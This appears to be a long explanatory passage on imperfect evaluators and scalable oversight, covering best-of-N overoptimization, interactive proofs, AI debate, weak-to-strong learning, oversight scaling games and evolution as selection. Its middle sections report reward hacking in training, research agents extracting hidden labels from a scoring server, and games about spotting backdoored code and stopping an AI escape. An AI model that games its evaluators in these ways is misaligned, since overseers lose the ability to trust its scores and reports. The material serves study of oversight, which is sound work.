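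The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies, so choosing better judges does not remove the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent votes, and the best single judge did better than the panel. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28 per cent of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared mistakes.

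### Picking the highest score

Many evaluators give each candidate a score instead of accepting or rejecting it, and the system submits the candidate with the highest score. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator has overrated it. The winner has usually benefited from both, so its score tends to exaggerate its quality. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

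A noisy score can still be very useful. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves. The share of the winner's lead that reflects real quality is then, on average:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error vary equally, the share is one half. Among 1,000 candidates, the highest score will be about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above the average, so the winner's true quality will be about 2.3 above it, roughly the level of the top 1 per cent of candidates. The best candidate would be about 3.2 above the average, so the evaluator's choice falls short of the best but is still good. More candidates would improve the result further.

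Other kinds of error can reverse this. Suppose the evaluator has a bug that adds a huge and variable bonus to the score of one candidate in 1,000, regardless of quality. With ten candidates, there is a 99 per cent chance that none triggers the bug, so the evaluator usually picks well. With 10,000, the winner is almost certainly the candidate with the largest bonus, so the evaluator is in effect picking at random, even though its average accuracy is nearly the same in both cases.

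*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the general rule when each score is quality plus an independent error and quality has an upper limit. If errors follow a bell curve, picking from more candidates always helps. If large errors are somewhat more common than in a bell curve, the benefit levels off. If very large errors are common enough, the chosen candidate's quality eventually returns to the average. It can even fall below average when errors vary more for poor candidates than for good ones, because the most overrated candidates will then be poor.

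The errors that matter are those at the top of the score range. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of scores almost half the time. A flaw that affects only the top 0.1 per cent would rarely show up in a trial with 64 candidates but would usually affect the winner in a search through several thousand.

Gui and colleagues checked how often this happens with real reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. They tested 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 candidates for each question. In six of them, all involving writing code, the answers in the top eighth of scores were right less often than average. One reward model did best when it chose between two candidates, and did 5.9 percentage points worse when it chose among 32. Three others did up to 17 points worse than a random choice. So with a few dozen candidates,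 this failure is uncommon but can be severe.

Scores and votes also have different strengths. In Iyengar's data, selecting answers by a score that combined many weak evaluators was correct on 86 to 93 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81 per cent for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA the same method was correct on only 43 per cent, less than a single judgement by a randomly chosen judge.

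### How much selection an evaluator can support

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes with the number of candidates. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. For each request, they generated many answers, picked the one that a small model scored highest, and scored it with the large model. As the number of candidates grew, the large model's score first rose and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

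They summarised the results in a formula. Let d measure how far selection shifts the output from what the generator usually produces. When the evaluator picks the best of N candidates, d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N. The true improvement is then:

improvement = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how well the evaluator tracks quality for ordinary candidates, and β reflects how badly it fails on extreme ones. Larger evaluators had a smaller β. The researchers chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

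The formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and the improvement disappears when d is twice as large. But d grows very slowly with N, so picking from random candidates is a slow way to exploit an evaluator's weaknesses. If quality peaked at 1,000 candidates and the formula held indefinitely, losing all the improvement would take about 50 billion candidates.

The fall can be much faster when a bad output is highly overrated and not too rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a calculated example with only five possible outputs. As the number of candidates increases to 4,096, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, the true reward of the output the evaluator rates highest.

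Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the limit to how much information the evaluator has. They model an evaluator that learns only from M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, whatever method the evaluator uses to learn from them, the largest improvement that selection can achieve is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

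K is the same quantity as d², so it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If there are too few candidates, or the evaluator has seen too few comparisons, adding more of the other cannot help.

They tested this by training small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger one, then using the small models to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best improvement followed the predicted curve closely. The curve is very flat, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. Ashby had argued that selecting better than chance requires information, and this result indicates how much. A weak evaluator can support some selection, but each further improvement requires many times more information about what is actually good.

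### Errors that candidates learn to exploit

With a fixed generator, outputs that the evaluator wrongly accepts appear at a constant rate. Training changes the generator so that it produces more of whatever the evaluator accepted, including those outputs accepted by mistake.

Suppose 27 per cent of a generator's outputs are good, and the evaluator accepts 90 per cent of them. One output in 10,000 is an exploit, meaning a bad output that the evaluator always accepts, and the evaluator rejects every other bad output. The precision ceiling for a single selection is above 99.9 per cent. Now suppose each new generator produces good outputs and exploits in the proportions that the evaluator accepted in the previous round. The ratio of exploits to good outputs then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each round. After 75 rounds the two are equally common, and after 100 rounds about 93 per cent of outputs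 are exploits.

An exploit has this advantage only if the evaluator accepts it more reliably than a good output, or if it is easier for the generator to learn. Random mistakes don't create this advantage because they don't consistently favor any kind of output. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect evaluators, concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to trigger make its progress stall or collapse.

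Even when an evaluator has a consistent flaw, the generator does not always learn to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on models that learned to write code using tests that accepted some wrong programs. The models improved anyway, and the amount of wrong code that earned a reward stayed flat during training. This may be because correct programs earned the same reward, so the models had little to gain from learning to write wrong ones.

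*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a case in which training did exploit the flaw. A model had to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. The evaluator rewarded it for citing features that were sufficient to produce the decision, but did not penalise it for citing unnecessary ones. The model learned to cite too many features, and in one late example it cited eight when only three mattered. After 150 training steps, the evaluator's score had reached 0.940, while an exact check showed that the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

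A generator does not need intelligence or intent to exploit an evaluator in this way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which simulated evolution exploited researchers' tests. In one, Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves with occasional mutations, and he wanted to stop mutations from speeding up the copying. After every mutation, his system measured the new program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent.

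At first the copying speeds stayed constant, but later they began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly elsewhere. He changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Certain tasks sped up a program's copying, and programs then evolved that performed those tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds within each family of programs as they ran, and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

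The test deleted the fast programs it detected, leaving the ones it missed to reproduce. None of those programs had a model of the test, but a capable AI might work out how its evaluator functions and deliberately exploit it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formula might fail for stronger ones.

An evaluator's measured error rates can go out of date even if the evaluator never changes. *Checking the Checkers* cites an evaluator whose false accept rate rose from 32 to 83 per cent as the generator became stronger. If half the candidates were good and the true accept rate were 0.9, that change would lower the precision ceiling from about 74 to 52 per cent.

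If an evaluator gives scores, adjusting the passing threshold may help. Iyengar found that for 16 of 19 reward models, a stronger generator's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than a weaker generator's did. The difference disappeared when each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed. Setting these thresholds requires knowing which answers are correct in at least a sample. A fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to adjust, so someone has to write better tests.

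## Can a weak judge be helped to judge something stronger?

An evaluator that sees only finished candidates is limited by its own error rates. It can do much better if it can ask questions, even when only the system it does not trust can answer them.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, a judge with limited computing power questions a prover that may be far more powerful and may be lying. The questions must let an honest prover convince the judge of a true claim, while giving a dishonest prover almost no chance of convincing it of a false one.

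Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised the standard example in 1986. A graph is a set of dots, some joined by lines, and two graphs count as the same if renaming the dots turns one into the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, but they are different graphs. A difference can be much harder to find when the graphs have thousands of dots.

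Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs differ. The judge secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles the names of its dots and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always work out the answer. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so any prover can only guess. A cheating prover therefore has a one in two chance of passing each round, and about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

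The judge doesn't need a method for comparing graphs because it made each question itself and so knows the right answer, just as someone who multiplies two primes knows the factors of the product. The coin toss has to stay secret because a prover that saw it could answer correctly even if the graphs were the same.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a judge can check a "yes" in polynomial time by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Questioning therefore lets the judge check a "yes" to any problem in NP, and also claims for which nobody knows of a short certificate, such as the claim that there are exactly 8,412,306 ways of assigning workers to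 jobs.

The main technique is easiest to follow for a long sum. Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial g over all the billion or so ways of setting its 30 variables to 0 or 1. The prover first gives a polynomial p(x), supposedly the sum over the other 29 variables when the first one equals x. The judge checks that p(0) + p(1) equals the claimed total, picks a random number r, and asks the prover to justify p(r), a sum over only 29 variables, in the same way. After 30 rounds there is nothing left to add up, and the judge checks the last claim by calculating a single value of g.

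If the original total was false, p must be wrong. A wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at only a few points, so p(r) is almost certainly wrong too. The prover has to keep defending false claims until the judge checks the last one by its own calculation and finds that it is false.

This works only for claims that someone can turn into polynomials, and nobody knows how to do that for the claim that a summary is fair or a plan is safe. The theorem also puts no limit on how much work the prover has to do.

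### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding an opponent for the prover. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal relies on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

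One of their protocols settles disputes about long computations. Suppose Alice claims that a program will print 7 after a million steps, and Bob disagrees. The judge has time to check only one step. Alice has to state the contents of the computer's memory after 500,000 steps. If her final result is wrong, the first or second half must contain an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states the contents of memory at the middle of that half, Bob says which quarter contains the error, and so on. About 20 halvings reduce the dispute to a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice was honest throughout, every step is correct and Bob has no error to point to.

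Irving and his co-authors prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. A judge who sees only an answer and a certificate can check only problems in NP. Interactive proofs cover the same problems as debate, but a debate's judge doesn't need random numbers or polynomials. The debaters can argue about code, documents or the moves of a game. For example, a novice who cannot assess an opening move by AlphaZero can have two copies of AlphaZero play out the game and then count the score.

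The judge may have to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the operation's two inputs and the result Alice gave for it. For a calculation with a million operations, that comes to 23 bits.

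In their only experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents compete to convince a classifier that saw just six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This judge was a small program, and the agents could not lie about the pixels they revealed.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

The theorem assumes optimal play, which may take more computation than any real system can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. These protocols also cover systems that behave randomly, which the halving protocol does not, but they require the debaters to write out the whole argument so that a person could check it.

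A different weakness of shorter debates, in which Alice breaks a claim into parts and Bob picks one to dispute, is that Bob may know some part is false but be unable to tell which. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A fast test tells both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, Bob would have to find a factor, and for a large enough number no published method lets an ordinary computer do that in a feasible time. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where Alice is right. Even if he guesses correctly, she can divide that range into ten more.

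Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that such arguments arose without prompting in experiments Beth Barnes described in 2020. The halving protocol avoids the problem only if Bob can run the program himself.

Their answer is to have Bob estimate the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, instead of looking for the flaw. Alice then has to pick a claim for which his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob's estimate was.

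In the example, Bob can say that each of the ten claims is 90 per cent likely to be true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the claim she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she divides that claim's range into ten, he can be off by only about a hundredth. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither of them can find.

The main theorem has two parts. For any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low and takes only moderately more computation than hers. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows whether each of her claims is true and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have only a small effect on the whole. For instance, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority remains even if a sixth of all the studies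 turn out to be worthless. An argument that fails if any one of a thousand steps fails is much less stable, and the protocol may reject it even when it is correct.

The computation Bob needs also limits how Alice can divide an argument. The bound on it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each stage, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The main theorem in an earlier version of the theory relied on a faulty definition of stability, an error that three of the present co-authors found and fixed.

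### Debate with real judges

People judge somewhat better after a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, accuracy did not improve.

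The starting figure is low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The debates corrected many errors but left people only moderately better than chance, which was 50 per cent. When the researchers combined group members' answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose to 65.3 per cent.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

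Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and defends it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a reported flaw is usually easier to confirm than to find. This helps only if the critic finds real flaws and the judge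 checks them.

Where debate helped, it lowered the judge's false accept rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct solutions. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Training is a harder test, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics using the verdicts of a smaller judge model, which could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself. The trained model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. They then trained the same model to act as both solver and critic, and rewarded the critic for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer,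 and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

That peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers. Even without the critic, the model at its best did better than the weak judge that trained it, although it would have got worse if training had continued. Without the true answers, which the researchers used only for measurement, nobody would have known when to stop.

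The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevented some detailed explanations that might have helped. They expect training by debate to usually end with one side exploiting the judge unless someone restricts the players.

### Checking one step at a time

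A judge can also check a solution step by step while the generator is still producing it. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the generator gets each step right one time in ten. The chance that it gets all 20 right in a single attempt is one in 10^20. If the judge can check each step perfectly, the generator can keep each correct step and retry each wrong one, so it will need about 200 tries in total.

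The checker's mistakes still accumulate over the steps. If it accepts every correct step and 1 per cent of wrong ones, then by the formula for the precision ceiling each accepted step is right with probability 0.1/0.109, or about 92 per cent. All 20 steps are then right only 18 per cent of the time. Lowering the false accept rate to one in 10,000 raises that figure to 98 per cent. A checker that saw only complete solutions would need a false accept rate of about one in 10^20 for even half of the solutions it accepted to be right.

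Lean's kernel can check single proof steps because people programmed it with the rules of logic. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how a program could learn to check steps in fields where nobody has written down the rules. The learner starts with a set of possible checkers, one of which always agrees with an expert. It uses its current best guess to accept or reject the generator's steps. The expert then points out its mistakes, which requires recognising a correct step but not finding one.

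The number of corrections depends on which mistakes the learner may make. If it follows the majority of the remaining checkers, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a learner that starts with a million checkers makes fewer than 20 mistakes, though some may be false accepts. If the learner must never accept a wrong step, it has to reject every step that any remaining checker rejects, and in the worst case it will reject 999,999 correct steps before it finds the right checker. If it may accept one wrong step, the worst case falls to about 1,400 mistakes.

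After training, the combined system either gives a solution or answers "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues prove that it rarely gives a wrong solution if the learner made few false accepts in training, and that it rarely abstains on problems for which the generator is good enough. The generator can also be a collection of models with different strengths. One might supply the calculus in a proof and another the geometry, so that they solve problems none could solve alone.

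These results depend on strong assumptions. It must be possible to judge each step from the problem and the steps before it, and one of the checkers the learner starts with must be perfect. The generator must have a reasonable chance of continuing from any correct beginning it produces, which rules out steps that are valid but lead nowhere. Finally, the checker must train on solutions produced under its own decisions. If it trains only on examples that a perfect checker supervised, those examples won't show how the generator behaves after a checker wrongly rejects a good step, and it may accept errors that were missing from its training.

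### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong model can sometimes learn the right rule from partly wrong labels, so a weak judge's mistakes can matter less than its error rate suggests. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI called this weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, a much weaker predecessor. Their method let GPT-4's answers differ from those labels when its confidence was high. Trained this way, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

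The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is the strong model trained on labels from the weak model, its teacher, and the ceiling is the same model trained on true labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

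Whether a student does better than its teacher depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 20 per cent of them wrong at random. No pattern in the reviews predicts those errors, so the rule that best fits the labels is the true one. A student that learns this rule will agree with only 80 per cent of the teacher's labels but will be right about nearly every new review. Suppose another teacher gets 20 per cent wrong because it takes every sarcastic review literally. The rule that best fits its labels includes that mistake, and a capable student can learn the rule and be right about only 80 per cent of new reviews.

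Irving and colleagues had made the same point in 2018, writing that a model trained directly on a judge's answers can improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors. A strong student may still avoid a systematic error if it can already draw the right distinction fairly well and training stops before it learns the teacher's version. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes, as panels of AI judges do, and a student has no basis for correcting a mistake it shares with its teacher.

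Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using AI agents to look for better methods. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters taught a later one with four billion to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and recovered 0.97 for about $18,000.

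Several of the agents' methods find and discount labels that are probably wrong. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe one that recovered 0.93. It searches the untrained student's internal activity for a pattern that consistently favours one answer over the other, even when their order is reversed. When the pattern disagrees with the teacher's label, the method gives that example very little weight in training. Another method, which recovered 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best match those of similar examples, measuring similarity by the student's internal representations. Both methods use information already in the student to identify the teacher's likely errors.

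The agents' best method also worked on two other tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematical answers and 0.47 in judging code. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

A more basic reason for caution about the figure of 0.97 is that the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels. The labels therefore guided the search for a method, even though the agents had no direct access to them and the student was not trained on them. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would have no such scores. They would have to find a method on problems they could mark and trust it to work on the others.

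The agents also exploited the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematical problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted true labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught but had not predicted any of these tricks.

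### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system gets stronger. They had language models of different abilities play four games, with one side as overseer and the other trying to defeat it. They rated the models' skill in each game by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. They related that skill to the models' general ability, measured by ratings from a public website where people compare chatbots.

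| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates come from lines fitted to the results, and they may be too pessimistic for some games. In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, even the strongest attackers beat the weakest overseers only about half the time.

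The fitted lines also differ in slope. In debates, better models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, so general progress favoured the overseer. In Backdoor Code, general progress favoured the attacker, mainly because stronger models more often wrote malicious code that worked, not because they hid it better.

Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose skill at both roles rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. If the final system is 1,000 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, checking it directly leaves the overseer 200 points behind, with a 24 per cent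 chance of success. With five steps of 200 points each, every overseer is 600 points ahead and succeeds 97 per cent of the time, so the chain succeeds about 86 per cent of the time.

Without that advantage, a chain of overseers does worse than one direct check. If overseer and opponent are evenly matched at equal ability and the total gap is 400 points, one direct check succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two links of 200 points succeed 6 per cent of the time. A weak system can therefore hand over trust in small steps only if overseeing is substantially easier than defeating oversight. The calculation also assumes that the links are independent, but the next overseer may share a flaw that the previous one missed.

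Newer experiments suggest that whether debate helps depends on more than the gap in ability between judge and debater. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, debate clearly helped even though the judge could solve only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles by itself and the debater could solve 62.5 per cent. Debate did not help a pair of models that solved 59 and 68 per cent of the programming problems. Kenton and colleagues found that a model learned to exploit a judge faster when the judge was weaker, but an extra round of debate made up for the weakness.

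The best form of help may also depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares ordinary debate with a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. For the weakest judge, the cooperative format was 6.3 percentage points better on average, but for two stronger judges it was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. The paper suggests that a strong judge can learn from the conflict between two sophisticated arguments, while a weak one finds it easier to check an agreement reached in small steps.

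## How did natural selection produce intelligence, and could a computer repeat it?

Over roughly 600 million years, natural selection turned small animals with simple networks of nerve cells into people, without a plan or any concept of intelligence. This is the standard counterexample to the claim that only an intelligent evaluator can select a more intelligent system. Mahoney excluded evolution from his definition of self-improvement because evolution relies on an external test. But a self-improving program can use an external test too, so it matters what kind of test natural selection is and whether a computer has enough computing power to run a similar one.

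### Survival as an evaluator

Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes generate variants, and the environment tests whether each one survives and reproduces. This test measures only results, so it needs no model of what caused them. If a mutation changes how a mouse's brain processes sound, and mice with the mutation escape more owls, the mutation tends to spread.

This test is very noisy for one animal but can be extremely reliable for a whole population. In the standard mathematical model, a new mutation that increases the average number of offspring by 1 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to a whole population of 10,000 animals. It usually disappears by bad luck while only a few animals carry it. A mutation that reduces the average number of offspring by 1 per cent has about one chance in 10^175 of spreading to the whole population, because thousands of its carriers would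 have to be lucky for many generations.

The true accept rate is therefore only 2 per cent, but the false accept rate is practically zero. Losing 98 per cent of the good mutations mostly slows evolution, since similar ones arise again. The test is much worse at detecting tiny differences. A mutation that reduces the number of offspring by one in a million spreads about as often as one that has no effect.

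Natural selection favors whatever helps an organism reproduce, and intelligence is only one way to do that. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that a better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, and that learning is little use to an animal that will probably die soon. Miconi notes in *Evolution and Complexity* (2008) that selection can also make brains simpler, as it has in some salamanders and bats.

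### Cumulative selection

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet* to explain how selection can find things that chance alone never would. "Methinks it is like a weasel" has 28 characters, counting spaces. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 10^40. A computer that tried a billion billion random strings a second would need hundreds of trillions of years on average to find the right one.

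Dawkins's program started with a random string and made many copies of it with occasional errors. It kept the copy that most resembled the target phrase, made copies of that one, and repeated the process. In three runs, it took between 41 and 64 generations to reach the phrase.

Suppose each generation has 100 copies, and each character has a 5 per cent chance of changing to a random one. When 27 characters are right, about a quarter of the copies keep all 27, so the program almost never loses a correct character. About one copy in 2,000 keeps them all and also corrects the last character, so that correction takes about 20 generations. Earlier corrections come faster because more errors remain. The whole search takes about 75 generations, or 7,500 strings instead of 10^40.

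Dawkins's program must contain the target phrase to compare strings with it. He acknowledged that the example was misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant goal. But the search is fast because the program keeps partial matches. If it reported only whether a string matched the phrase exactly, it would still contain the target, and the search would again take about 10^40 strings.

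In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues showed this without giving the answer in advance. They used the same kind of self-copying programs as Ofria's experiment on copying speeds. Programs earned extra running time for performing logical operations on pairs of numbers, and the researchers checked only the results. The hardest operation was comparing two numbers digit by digit and reporting where they matched. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when it was the only operation rewarded.

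Cumulative selection therefore needs a test that rewards partial progress, and it needs intermediate forms that are useful in themselves. A patch of light-sensitive cells, for example, helps an animal even without a lens. Offspring must also inherit their parents' advantages while differing from them a little. Miconi adds that working designs tend to lie near other working designs. A working clock with one small random change is far more likely to work than a random pile of gears.

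### When selection prevents progress

Cumulative selection can also do worse than random search. A random search will eventually try every design, but a search that starts from previous winners can get stuck if all the nearby designs are worse. Miconi argues that evolution produces a lasting rise in maximum complexity, by which he means roughly the number and variety of parts that work together, only if three conditions hold. First, the generator must be able to produce complex designs that work. Second, the selection rule must not impose a limit on complexity. Third, the possible steps from existing designs to successful designs of equal or greater complexity must outnumber the steps to designs that would make the existing ones fail.

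This condition matters because competitors and parasites evolve too. A moderately complex organism might be one mutation away from something better, but a new parasite could wipe it out before that mutation occurs. If this happens too often, complexity stops rising, even though a better design is always one mutation away.

Natural selection doesn't favour complexity in general. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, cancer cells have evolved into parasites that spread from animal to animal, so complex mammals have given rise to successful single-celled species. Miconi thinks maximum complexity has risen mostly because life began near the minimum. Lineages became simpler as well as more complex, but they had much more room to gain complexity than to lose it.

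A stronger, mathematical objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. They imply that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring the candidates. If a million designs can each pass or fail a test, and every possible combination of results is equally likely, then testing some designs reveals nothing about the others. Modifying the designs that passed therefore works no better than modifying those that failed.

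However, almost all of those assignments are as patternless as a record of coin tosses, while real problems have patterns. Horses with slightly different leg lengths usually run at about the same speed, so one horse's speed is evidence of how fast similar horses run. The theorems do show that selection cannot work on every problem. It needs a mutation rule that suits the problem's structure, and in a computer someone has to find that rule.

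### Was human intelligence a fluke?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argue that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this assumes intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, just as they would if it succeeded on nearly every planet. This is an observer selection effect, because people can only observe a history that led to observers. If intelligence required that much luck, a computer that replayed the Earth's history once would almost certainly fail to produce it.

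Mahoney's argument still fails despite this effect, because a single success is enough to show that an unintelligent evaluator can select an intelligent system. But the effect leaves open how many attempts a success takes, and therefore what resources it requires.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's own existence is evidence for theories under which more observers exist. If the easy and hard theories start out equally likely, the assumption makes the easy one about 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that, and some people consider this a reason to reject the assumption.

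The main alternative uses only the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind. Every evolved observer lives on a planet where observers evolved, so the fact that we do too favours neither theory on its own. But facts that observers did not need for their own existence can still be informative. For example, suppose echolocation evolves either on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding bats on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis against the first by 100.

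Octopuses evolved intelligence separately from people. Their last common ancestor with people was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately. This suggests that evolving a fairly capable brain from a primitive nervous system did not take extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about features that all these animals inherited from a common ancestor, such as nerve cells, and about the last step to human intelligence. That step happened only once, but people may have prevented other species from taking it by occupying the niche first.

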